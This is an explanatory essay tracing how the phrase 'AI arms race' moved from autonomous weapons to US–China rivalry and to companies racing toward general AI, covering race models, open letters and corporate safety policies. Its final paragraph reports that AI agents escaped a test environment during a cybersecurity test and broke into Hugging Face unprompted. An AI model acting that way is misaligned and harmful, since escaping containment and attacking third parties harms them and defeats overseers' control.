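Armstrong and colleagues called this scenario an AI arms race, although the teams in their model have no weapons and could as easily be companies as states. No team's arms or budget grows, so neither Wallace's definition nor Huntington's would apply. The model is closer to a sporting race with a single prize, and its results depend on the assumption that the first AI will be so powerful that coming second is worth little.

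Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought these ideas to a much wider public and made "decisive strategic advantage" a standard term. Bostrom pointed out that a team will race if it fears that a competitor is about to overtake it, even if no such competitor exists. The Allies hurried to build the atomic bomb partly because they wrongly thought that Germany might be close to one.

### Later models

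Later researchers have kept the basic trade-off between safety and speed but changed almost everything else. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, objected that in the 2013 model the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead, whereas real research involves luck. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) accounts for luck by giving a lead of Δ a 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)) probability of winning if both sides hold back, where σ measures the uncertainty and e is about 2.718. A lead of 0.2 then wins 73% of the time if σ is 0.2, but only 55% if σ is 1.

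The 2013 finding about information reverses when luck plays a large enough part in the race. In the published version of *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found that knowing everyone's capability is less dangerous than knowing only one's own, except in races where small leads nearly decide the outcome. Teams that learn they are far apart relax, and this outweighs the danger from those that learn they are close. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities also make it harder for two firms to keep to a safe pace. The case for secrecy is therefore the weakest of the 2013 results, while the finding on enmity has held up much better.

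*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race that unfolds over time. Two states learn about a technology at random intervals. In each period, a state can wait or deploy a version of the technology. A more capable version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that waits may learn how to get the same performance more safely, which teams in the 2013 model cannot do.

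In the 2013 model a smaller lead is always at least as dangerous as a larger one, but in Stafford and colleagues' model a close race can be safer. If enmity is high and the state that is behind has technology good enough to give it a chance, it will gamble on that technology now because it expects to lose otherwise. Once it catches up, it can be more careful. They compare it to a runner who is behind near the end of a race but close enough to win by cutting a corner. If enmity is moderate, or the state is too far behind to have much chance, it waits, and in that case catching up makes the race more dangerous.

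They also found that a safer technology can lead to a more dangerous race. In one example with low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17% at each attempt. Above about 20%, there is an equilibrium in which both hold back until the weaker state catches up, and even then they deploy a less powerful version. Engineers who reduced the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall. This example assumes the safest equilibrium available and particular values for the other quantities, so it doesn't show how often this would happen. Higher enmity never made the race safer in their model.

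Models differ on whether racing is inevitable. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race to general AI in which each side fears that the other will move first. A disaster would hurt a country equally whoever caused it, so the risk of one gives neither side a reason to let its rival go first, and both rush. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues instead that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. The result depends on the size of the prize and the chance of disaster, which nobody knows how to measure.

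These models also grew out of economic research unrelated to weapons. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* traces its approach to economists' models of patent races from 1979 onwards, in which firms compete to make an invention first. Stafford and colleagues drew on both those models and models of arms races.

### Two principles at Asilomar

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers together at Asilomar in California. The resulting *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) treat the two kinds of race separately. Principle 5, "Race Avoidance", states that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, the danger described in "Racing to the Precipice". Principle 18, "AI Arms Race", covers only lethal autonomous weapons. Principle 23 states that superintelligence should benefit all humanity, not just one state or organisation.

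The institute's own commentary did not always keep the weapons race separate from the race between companies. A footnote in *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* (Conn, 2017) explains that Principle 18 is about weapons and that companies racing to build AI belong under the other principle. But the article opens by describing a race to create ever more powerful AI alongside governments' tests of AI in weapons, and compares the result with the nuclear arms race. The researchers Conn quotes also meant different things by an AI arms race. Toby Walsh was worried about "stupid AI" that could not tell soldiers from civilians, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about superintelligence, thought an AI arms race would probably lead to an existential catastrophe.

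In August 2017, the term "arms race" also appeared in a discussion of competition between AI companies. In *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, Conn (2017) quoted Elon Musk, who said that companies have to race because a competitor would otherwise crush them. She also quoted Patrick Lin, a philosopher who had worked on the ethics of military robots, on how to avoid "an arms race", although the principle the article discusses does not mention arms. The same month, Musk signed a letter from company founders against an arms race in autonomous weapons.

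Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who had written about the dangers of superintelligent machines since the early 2000s, signed the 2015 letter. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, he welcomed Principle 18 but found it too narrow, because people were beginning to use AI for economic and political as well as military competition.

### Borrowed or invented twice?

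The dates are not evidence that the theorists borrowed the idea from the weapons campaign. Sharkey warned of a robot arms race in 2008, and Shulman was comparing AI with nuclear weapons by 2009. Shulman may have heard of Sharkey's warning, but when Shulman and Armstrong discussed military robots in 2011, they were explaining why an AI arms race would be about something else. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, an essay on superintelligence, likewise refers readers to Shulman.

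Both groups had a common source in the Cold War. Anyone in 2009 describing a dangerous competition between governments over a new technology would have thought of nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that popular writers still compare AI with the nuclear arms race, while scholars mostly agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology. Many scholars accept that it could include an arms race in military AI.

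But the two groups were never completely separate. Steve Omohundro, who told the New York Times in 2014 that an autonomous weapons race had begun, had written the argument about resource-seeking AI that Shulman and Armstrong cited in 2011. Stuart Russell, who announced the 2015 letter, was also one of the best-known computer scientists warning about superintelligence. Bostrom, Hawking, Musk and Russell were all scientific advisers to the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark and others had founded in 2014 largely because of such dangers.

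Some of the borrowing may therefore have gone the other way. Sharkey had spoken of robots, and Human Rights Watch of fully autonomous weapons, but the theorists were already using the phrase "AI arms race" by 2011. "Racing to the Precipice" used it in the first sentence of its abstract in 2013. The institute that helped to organise the 2015 letter had close ties to these theorists. No document shows that the letter's drafters took the phrase from the theorists, and AI researchers could easily have invented it themselves, so this remains a guess. Early drafts or correspondence might settle it.

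Whoever used the phrase first, the letter gave it a much larger audience than a technical report could. After 2015, the two discussions increasingly drew on the same literature. By 2022, Stafford and colleagues were citing Altmann and Sauer on autonomous weapons and Bostrom on existential risk in one paper. They used "AI weapons" as shorthand for any use of AI by which a state increases its relative power, including logistics and disinformation.

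## How did the phrase move to rivalry between the United States and China?

In early 2017, most people who wrote about an AI arms race still meant weapons and hoped to stop it. That March, the Future of Life Institute ended an article on the subject by asking readers, "How can it be prevented?" Five years later, the phrase usually meant the rivalry between the United States and China over all kinds of AI, and most people in Washington wanted to know how to win.

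### A plan, a remark and a tweet

On 20 July 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan. The plan called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan (then about $150 billion). It covered the armed forces as well as farming, health care, schools and courts. It also described AI as a new focus of international competition, so the language of rivalry came from China as well as the United States.

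American fears of losing an AI race to China began with this plan, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history from 2026. The consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded to the plan with a sponsored article describing a contest at least as important as the space race. But earlier in 2017 a Pentagon report had already warned that Chinese access to the same technologies could cost the United States its technological superiority. The plan added a target date to that concern. On 8 August, less than three weeks after the plan came out, Wired ran the headline "For Superpowers, Artificial Intelligence Fuels New Global Arms Race".

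On 1 September Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that AI was the future of all mankind. "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world," he said. He also spoke of dangers that are hard to predict. The Moscow Times reported that he said it was important to prevent monopolies and promised that Russia would share the technology if it took the lead. Most people who quote the remark leave out these points. Meyer (2017) pointed out at the time, in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, that some outlets had turned the remark into a Russian plan to take over the world.

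Elon Musk replied on Twitter three days later. "Competition for AI superiority at national level most likely cause of WW3 imo," he wrote, naming China first and Russia second. He added that an AI might start the war itself if it decided that striking first was the most likely way to win. Two weeks earlier, Musk had signed the company founders' letter against autonomous weapons, but he was now warning about national competition in AI as a whole. He did not use the phrase "arms race", but Silicon Republic, an Irish technology site, used it in its report on his comments. It reported that Musk thought an "AI arms race" could destroy the world, and mentioned his call for a ban on killer robots in the next sentence.

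### From preventing a race to winning one

In 2018 the phrase "arms race" was applied both to autonomous weapons and to the great powers' rivalry over AI. That April Elsa Kania, an analyst of the Chinese military, described the great powers' AI ambitions in Defense One's *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* (2018). She also reported that AI researchers had called for a boycott of a Korean university for helping to "accelerate the arms race" in autonomous weapons. Google employees, meanwhile, wanted their company to leave Project Maven, which used AI to analyse footage from American military drones.

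The same year Michael Griffin, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, called for more spending on AI. "There might be an artificial intelligence arms race, but we're not yet in it," he said, in a remark that Scharre quotes in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. Griffin saw this as a reason to spend, whereas the signatories of the 2015 letter, who also thought the race had not begun, had seen it as good news and a reason to negotiate.

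Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, predicted in his June 2018 essay "AI Nationalism" that machine learning would disrupt economies and armies so badly that governments would have to act, leading to "a new kind of geopolitics". He expected states to support national champions, block foreign takeovers and compete for researchers. His main example was DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google had bought in 2014. The accelerating arms race he predicted had almost nothing to do with autonomous weapons, and a country could join it by blocking the sale of a software company. Hogarth regretted this race and hoped that governments would eventually treat AI as a global public good.

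Kai-Fu Lee's *AI Superpowers* came out that September. Lee, a venture capitalist who had run Google's business in China, argued that the hard research behind modern AI was mostly done, and that the advantage now lay with whoever had the most data and the most driven entrepreneurs. He thought China had the edge in both and would soon match or overtake the United States in developing and deploying AI. He was writing about food delivery, payment apps and face recognition. In his last chapter he asked readers to compare competition in AI with the early export of steam engines and light bulbs rather than with a global arms race.

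Few readers took that advice. The Economist summed up the book with the headline "In the struggle for AI supremacy, China will prevail". Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding reviewed the book for Foreign Affairs in November 2018, in *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, and thought its title and tone had invited that reading. They also disputed its thesis. They argued that deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress, had come from a long and continuing series of innovations, which favoured countries strong in basic research. Data mostly helps answer questions about the things it records, they said, so data on what Chinese shoppers buy does little to improve a missile. They added that China's plans often fell short. Analysts had put one semiconductor fund at $150 billion, but it had invested only $12 billion since 2014. Events over the next few years supported the reviewers more than Lee, because the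 advances in large language models came mainly from American research laboratories.

The change of verb is clearest in titles. In March 2017 Conn had called her article "Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?". In October 2018 Michael Auslin, a historian, published "Can the Pentagon Win the AI Arms Race?" in Foreign Affairs. A month later Bloomberg used the headline "China is Winning a New Global Arms Race". Late in 2019 Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur running for president, said in a Democratic debate that the United States might already be "losing the AI arms race to China". He cited China's data and research spending. Unlike the political scientists, Yang used the term for a contest that a country could win.

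Campaigners still used the phrase in its old sense. In May 2019 the Dutch peace organisation PAX reported "clear signs of the start of an AI arms race", meaning that seven countries, including the United States and South Korea, were giving computers more of the decision to kill. Axios' *Avoiding the AI weapons race* (2019) covered the report as a warning about a race with no winners. Some specialists also resisted the idea of a race between two countries. The political scientist Michael Horowitz agreed in CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) that an AI arms race was coming, but he expected many races among many countries, and some violent groups, because AI is a general-purpose technology.

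Will Roper, who ran procurement for the US Air Force, warned in Wired in 2020 of falling behind in a "digital arms race with China". He also called it a digital space race and said that the whole nation, not only the military, had to wake up. "The only thing worse than fearing AI itself is fearing not having it," he wrote. While the researchers had feared in 2015 that a major power would go ahead with AI weapons, Roper feared that his own country would move too slowly, both on weapons and in the next industrial revolution.

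### The commission and the chips

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who had predicted in 2017 that China would "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030. Its vice chair was Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, who wanted China's progress to be a "Sputnik moment" for Americans, like the Soviet satellite launch that had shocked them into the space race. In 2018, before the two men led the commission, Zwetsloot and colleagues had quoted them as leading voices of alarm.

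In its final report in March 2021, the commission wrote that the United States "must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China". It asked for more public money for research, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and AI companies, and tighter export controls on chipmaking machines. It also rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons, the remedy proposed in the letter that had brought the phrase "AI arms race" to public attention. The commission doubted that anyone could verify a ban and thought that Russia and China would probably not honour one. It treated the problem as a prisoner's dilemma in which cheating could not be detected, whereas the letter's signatories had hoped that governments mainly needed reassurance.

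The commission was open to some restraint. Its 2019 interim report had recommended talks with China and Russia about AI safety and the use of AI in nuclear command and control, much as American officials had negotiated arms control with the Soviet Union while trying to stay ahead of it.

Talk of rivalry became policy in October 2022, when the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had explained that the United States used to be content with staying a couple of generations ahead but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". The official reasons were mainly military, but Transformer reports that some officials also believed the first country to build general AI would gain lasting dominance, an idea Bostrom had popularised as a decisive strategic advantage.

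Transformer, drawing on reporting by Wired, names Jason Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan among the officials behind the controls. All three had worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Matheny, its founding director, had earlier done research at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which published "Racing to the Precipice", and had served on Schmidt's commission. The theorists' idea of a race to superintelligence could therefore have reached American policy on China without going through the campaign against autonomous weapons.

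Chip controls fit the metaphor awkwardly because they are meant to make the rival arm more slowly, whereas a country in Richardson's equations responds to its rival by arming faster. The controls also depend on a scarce input, which the 2015 signatories and Shulman and Armstrong had thought AI lacked. A cheap drone that hunts people needs no such input, but the largest AI systems need thousands of chips that only a few companies can make. Once the race had widened from drones to AI as a whole, a country could try to slow its rival by withholding those chips.

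### How much did talk of a race spread?

Zwetsloot and colleagues wrote that a Google search for "AI arms race" produced fewer than 300 results before 2016 and more than 50,000 by November 2018. Google's totals are rough estimates and the web grows every year, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but a rise of more than 150 times is too large to be only an artefact. The researchers also found that the news database LexisNexis was gaining an article on the subject almost every week.

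For CSET's *Mainframes*, published in August 2020, Andrew Imbrie and three colleagues searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs. They looked for what they called the competition frame, meaning any description of AI development as a race between two or more actors. They counted "arms race", "Sputnik moment", "battle for talent" and "two-man contest", and the rivals could be companies. They then sorted the uses by whether the writer invoked the race to explain the world, to motivate a change or to criticise the frame itself.

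The number of articles that used the frame grew, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. Most uses were explanatory, though a growing share were meant to motivate or criticise, especially in Defense One, which publishes opinion pieces. The Americans who most often used the frame to motivate came from technology companies, the Senate and the Pentagon, and the non-Americans came from the French and Russian governments. China may be missing from that list because all three outlets in the sample publish in English and two of them are American.

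A year later, *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) extended the search to 7.9 million articles from 325 news sources in the United States, of which 125,567 mentioned AI. It compared the competition frame with those of killer robots, mass unemployment and an economic gold rush.

| Frame | Uses, 2012–2019 | Uses, 2020 | Share of AI articles, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 974 | 728 | 1.3% |
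| Economic gold rush | 333 | 337 | 0.6% |
| World without work | 387 | 301 | 0.5% |
| Killer robots | 384 | 96 | 0.2% |

In 2015, killer robots came up in the news almost as often as competition. Over the whole period to 2019, competition came up about two and a half times as often as killer robots, and in 2020 more than seven times as often. This is the best numerical evidence that the weapons debate became less prominent in the news.

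It is weaker evidence that talk of a race took over. Judging by the percentages, about 56,000 of the AI articles, nearly half, appeared in 2020, so competition's share was about 1.4% before 2020 and 1.3% in 2020. Race stories increased because AI stories did, while killer robots stories did not keep up. The peak in 2015 may also be partly due to the open letter. The search counted any article in which "AI" appeared within 20 characters of "arms race", so a report that quoted the letter's warning would have counted as competition as well as killer robots.

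The competition frame is also not specific to China. PR Newswire, which distributes companies' press releases, accounts for 380 of its 1,702 uses. AI companies, led by Google, are the organisations mentioned most often in these articles, while foreign governments make up 1.4% of the organisations mentioned. The New York Times used the killer robots frame more often than the competition frame, by 121 to 105. LexisNexis did not include The Wall Street Journal or The Washington Post.

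Daniel Stone, a Cambridge researcher, later analysed 300,000 words of speech and writing about AI from the European Union, Britain and the United States. In *International AI Narratives Research*, Stone (2024) identified four dominant frames, which he calls journey-race, journey, war and building. He found that industry speakers, unlike campaigners, chose their frames deliberately. His categories differ too much from Georgetown's for his results to extend its series.

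CSET's researchers wrote that the arms race narrative "obscures more than it reveals" because it gives no guidance about which uses of AI deserve priority, and they feared that it would lead governments to neglect safety. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had warned in 2018 that such talk could itself bring about a race. Although CSET rejected the phrase, it still wanted the United States to stay ahead of China in strategic areas of AI, and its alumni went on to help design the chip controls.

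### Did the idea come from autonomous weapons?

In a December 2019 article in Foreign Policy, Alexander Pascal and Tim Hwang, who had both worked on technology policy, objected to Yang's remark. *Competition or Cooperation?*, a newsletter item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarised their argument. According to the summary, the arms-race mentality comes mainly from the belief that autonomous weapons will be decisive in international conflicts, and governments that hold this belief keep their research to themselves and lose the larger benefits of working together on problems such as climate change and disease.

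In the version republished by the Carnegie Endowment, *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* (Pascal and Hwang, 2019) gives a different explanation. It calls AI a Rorschach test onto which people project the mood of the time. It argues that as great-power competition again became a concern in Washington, people came to see AI as part of it, just as earlier fears about Japan and the Soviet Union had reflected American doubts about the country's own strength. The article mentions drones only to say that AI will improve them gradually for the foreseeable future.

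The record from 2017 to 2022 supports the Carnegie version's explanation much better. China's plan was mainly about the economy. Putin spoke of AI in general, Schmidt of industries, Lee of consumer apps and Yang of data. If beliefs about autonomous weapons had driven the talk, articles about killer robots should have risen along with articles about competition, but they fell behind.

The claim fits part of the Pentagon. From 2014, as deputy secretary, Work promoted a strategy that relied on AI and autonomous systems to offset the growing strength of Chinese and Russian forces, and in 2017 he helped to launch Project Maven. Roper also wrote as a buyer of weapons. These officials thought a war could be decided by machines that act faster than people, and they reached that view before most politicians had heard of an AI race. But even they were interested in much more than weapons that choose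 their own targets. Project Maven, for example, used AI to sort video.

The weapons debate therefore seems to have supplied vocabulary more than motive. The 2015 letter had made "AI arms race" familiar to journalists, so the phrase was available when rivalry with China became the main story. People in 2017 could also have taken a name for that rivalry directly from the Cold War, and many did, as the references to Sputnik and the Manhattan Project show.

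### "Yellow Techno-Peril"

Pascal and Hwang traced the alarm to American insecurity. Kerry McInerney, a Cambridge researcher, argued in *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024) that it also draws on a long history of racism against Asians. She collected American coverage in 2022 and 2023 through daily Google alerts for phrases such as "AI arms race" and "China US AI competition". She then read the articles closely to find what their writers took for granted, not whether particular writers held racist beliefs.

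McInerney begins with some Americans' description of the race as a contest between civilisations, which makes negotiation look pointless because it treats the rivals as different by nature. The idea comes from Samuel Huntington, the political scientist who wrote about arms races in 1958. In 1993 he predicted that the main conflicts after the Cold War would be between civilisations, such as the West and the Confucian world. McInerney quotes the journalist Craig Smith, who wrote in 2019 that China's advantage in AI might go back to Confucius, and that Chinese people accept limits on their liberties "with a docility that surprises Western observers". In 2023 an American general, Richard Moore, contrasted his country's "Judeo-Christian" moral compass with societies that have a different foundation.

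McInerney also thinks Americans have transferred two older attitudes to China. One is the "Yellow Peril", the fear that Asian peoples would overrun or dominate the West. In the 1980s that fear extended to Japanese technology, producing a mixture of envy and dread that scholars later named "techno-Orientalism". She sees a danger that suspicion of a foreign government will fall on people who look as if they come from that country. In Detroit in 1982, two men from the car industry beat Vincent Chin, a Chinese American, to death while blaming Japan for lost jobs. The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, began as a campaign against economic espionage but grew to include cases with almost any connection to China. MIT Technology Review found that 88% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage.

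The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a defence think tank, offers a simpler explanation for the rivalry itself. It argues that "tech-races are about politics", and that the two governments compete because they want to organise the world differently, with AI as a means of gaining the power to decide. The Soviet case supports this. Americans in the 1950s and 1960s spoke of gaps, races and a threat to their way of life when their rival was mostly European, and today's writers still borrow that language. McInerney accepts that criticism of the Chinese government's repression is legitimate, and that some of the alarm is about what that government does.

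This explanation fits Japan less well. Japan was a democracy and a military ally, yet Feigenbaum and McCorduck described its computer project as a threat to American pre-eminence. Ordinary commercial rivalry could explain their book, but it hardly explains the murder of a man who was not Japanese and had nothing to do with making cars.

Some of McInerney's evidence is weaker than the rest. She treats Scharre's comparison with competing species as an echo of theories about biologically different races, but Scharre borrowed it from Dawkins and Krebs and used it in an article arguing that the AI arms race does not exist. Kai-Fu Lee, who made the best-known case for China's advantage, was born in Taiwan and relied on his own experience of Chinese companies. The China Initiative was about espionage and research grants. It shows that suspicion of China can harm Chinese Americans, but not that talk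 of an AI race caused the harm.

A larger problem is that close reading cannot show how common the racial language is. McInerney reports Smith and Moore accurately, but she does not count how many articles in her collection resemble theirs and how many discuss chips and budgets without such language. Classifying American coverage of Soviet, Japanese and Chinese technology by the same rules would help separate the racial explanation from the political one. If writers explained Soviet successes by communism but Japanese and Chinese successes by national character, that would be strong evidence for her view.

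## How did the race become one between companies building general AI?

The idea of companies racing to build general AI is older than ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and a group of researchers founded OpenAI as a non-profit lab in December 2015, less than five months after the letter on autonomous weapons. Google had bought DeepMind the year before, and the founders did not want one company to control the most powerful AI. In a 2015 email that became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman argued that if somebody was going to build such AI anyway, it would be better if Google did not get there first. OpenAI therefore began as a competitor to Google, although it had no product to sell.

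In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that it was concerned about late-stage AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety ...". It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

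In the "Racing to the Precipice" model, a promise of this kind lets the leader take every precaution, but only if the promise is binding. OpenAI would have decided for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious enough, and nobody can reliably calculate a project's chance of success two years ahead. OpenAI also gave itself a reason to race when it wrote in the same charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocating for safety would not be enough.

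The promise still stood in early 2023, when OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* described it as helping other organisations "instead of racing with them". OpenAI also pointed to its cap on shareholders' returns, which gave it less reason to risk a catastrophe for profit. It gave up the cap when it restructured in 2025. Euronews (2026) reported that the company's new principles no longer included the promise to step aside. In April 2026, Altman wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" to it, and that the only solution was to share the technology so broadly that no one has the ring. Sharing it addresses the fear of a single winner, whereas the 2018 promise addressed the danger that rivals in a hurry would skimp on precautions.

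Meanwhile the number of competitors had grown. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 to put more emphasis on safety, and Musk, who had left OpenAI in 2018, started xAI in 2023. The founders of both companies expected to be more responsible than the people already in the race.

### A chatbot and a "code red"

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within weeks it changed how Google behaved. Google had a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, but had not opened it to the general public. CNBC reported that Google's managers told staff that wrong answers would do more harm to a company of its size than to a start-up. In December the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red".

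Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. The next day Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, showed a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", referring to Google. Bard gave a wrong answer about a space telescope in one of its first advertisements, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

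That month Time put the rivalry on its cover, with a story by Andrew Chow and Billy Perrigo called "The AI Arms Race Is Changing Everything". The competitors were technology companies adding chatbots to search engines and office software. Other journalists also used "arms race" to describe product launches. Much of the writing about China had already used the phrase without connecting it to autonomous weapons, and now writers were using it for competition that didn't involve states or armies.

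There was a real reaction behind the headline, however. Google had held back a product, then hurried it out after a competitor released a similar one. This is some of the best evidence that competition makes AI companies less cautious, though Google had been cautious partly to protect its reputation and its advertising business.

### Two letters from one institute

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, a more powerful model, the Future of Life Institute published another open letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments".

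| | 2015 letter | 2023 letter |
|---|---|---|
| What the race is in | AI weapons | Ever more powerful general-purpose models |
| Who is racing | Major military powers | AI laboratories |
| Has the race begun? | Not yet | Yes, and it is "out-of-control" |
| Main harm | Cheap weapons reach terrorists, dictators and warlords | Propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control over AI |
| Remedy | A ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
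| Who must act | Governments | Laboratories first, and governments if the laboratories refuse |

The 2023 signatories wrote of a "race" but not an "arms race". The institute that had made the phrase "AI arms race" familiar avoided it just as the press was applying it to chatbots.

The role of AI researchers had changed as well. The signatories of the 2015 letter had compared AI researchers to chemists and biologists who want nothing to do with weapons. By 2023 researchers were themselves in the race. Demis Hassabis, who had signed the 2015 letter, ran one of the laboratories that the 2023 letter asked to pause. Musk signed both letters, and registered xAI in the same month that the second was published.

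A pause in large training runs would be easier to check than a ban on autonomous drones, because few companies have enough chips for such runs. The signatories asked for a public and verifiable pause but didn't explain how to verify it. They quoted OpenAI's remark in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth in computing power, and said that point had come.

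No laboratory announced a pause in response. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, still thinks a pause made little sense at the time. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the models of 2023 could not deceive or manipulate people to any significant degree, so researchers could have learned little from them about those dangers. He compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable objection to a pause for technical research, but the signatories also wanted time to set up auditors and regulators, who would have had plenty of useful work to do in 2023.

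### How companies differ from states

A state that falls behind in an arms race may lose a war, whereas a company that falls behind loses customers and may fail or merge with a stronger one. Its engineers then find work elsewhere. John Schulman, for example, helped found OpenAI, moved to Anthropic and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, another AI start-up.

Companies also do not arm against each other. A better model from OpenAI threatens Anthropic's sales, not its territory. Rival companies even supply each other. Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centres, as International Business Times Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* reports.

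The most important difference is that companies, unlike the states in Jervis's security dilemma, have a government above them. The United States government can order every AI company in the country to take the same precautions, inspect them all and punish those that cheat, so that a careful company does not lose business to a careless one. It has no such power over companies in China.

Companies that agree with competitors to slow down may also be breaking antitrust law, which doesn't restrict states that agree to build fewer weapons. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Amodei's plan for joint limits therefore depends on an exemption from the American government. Altman replied that companies could start work on common safety standards without waiting for an exemption.

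None of this would matter much if the first company to build superintelligence gained a decisive strategic advantage. A government might then be unable to regulate the winner, and the losers could not try again with a better product. Anyone who expects this has reason to think the rivalry is as dangerous as one between states.

### Spending and promises

Spending is the most obvious evidence for a corporate race, but it is hard to interpret. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects that year, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025. Wallace's threshold for an arms race was growth of 10% a year. But the total covers everything the four companies build, including Amazon's warehouses, and a company that expected to sell more computing would build data centres even without a rival. In Richardson's equations this would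 be a large g, which can make spending rise quickly even if neither side reacts to the other.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in 2024 that the risk of spending too little was dramatically greater than the risk of spending too much. He added that Google could put any surplus to other uses, so the remark may reflect more than fear of falling behind.

Spending on this scale also creates pressure beyond competition with rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) estimates that about 40% of the American stock market is tied to AI, so a slowdown would hurt many people outside AI companies. In a January 2026 essay covered by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei called the money in AI a trap that makes restraint difficult.

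Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 is clearer evidence of competition. Since 2023 the company had promised to pause development if its safeguards were not ready for a more powerful model. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it dropped that promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI had also made its safety policy depend on its rivals in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

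### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement asking for tools that can slow automated AI development. SiliconANGLE reported 1,134 signatories that day in *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and Nolan (2026) put the number above 1,200 a day later in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories included Amodei, Schulman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

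*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, after which progress could outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Its signatories wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown but, unlike the 2023 signatories, did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

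These people know the industry from the inside, so their description of the pressure deserves weight. Still, it is only their account of a race, and their employers benefit from blaming competition for their own choices. OpenAI supported the statement, and Altman told reporters that the company had helped shape its wording.

Axios called the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma because a lab that slows down alone risks losing. A lab would face the same risk in an assurance game, where reliable information about the other labs could be enough to end the race without enforceable rules.

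In his essay of 12 September, Amodei provided for both possibilities. He wanted independent evaluators to work inside each company with the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments to seek an agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Infobae noted that this commits the company to outside monitoring, but that slowing down depends on others. Amodei said he was not proposing to halt training.

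He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And in July, during a cybersecurity test, a large group of OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to attack it.

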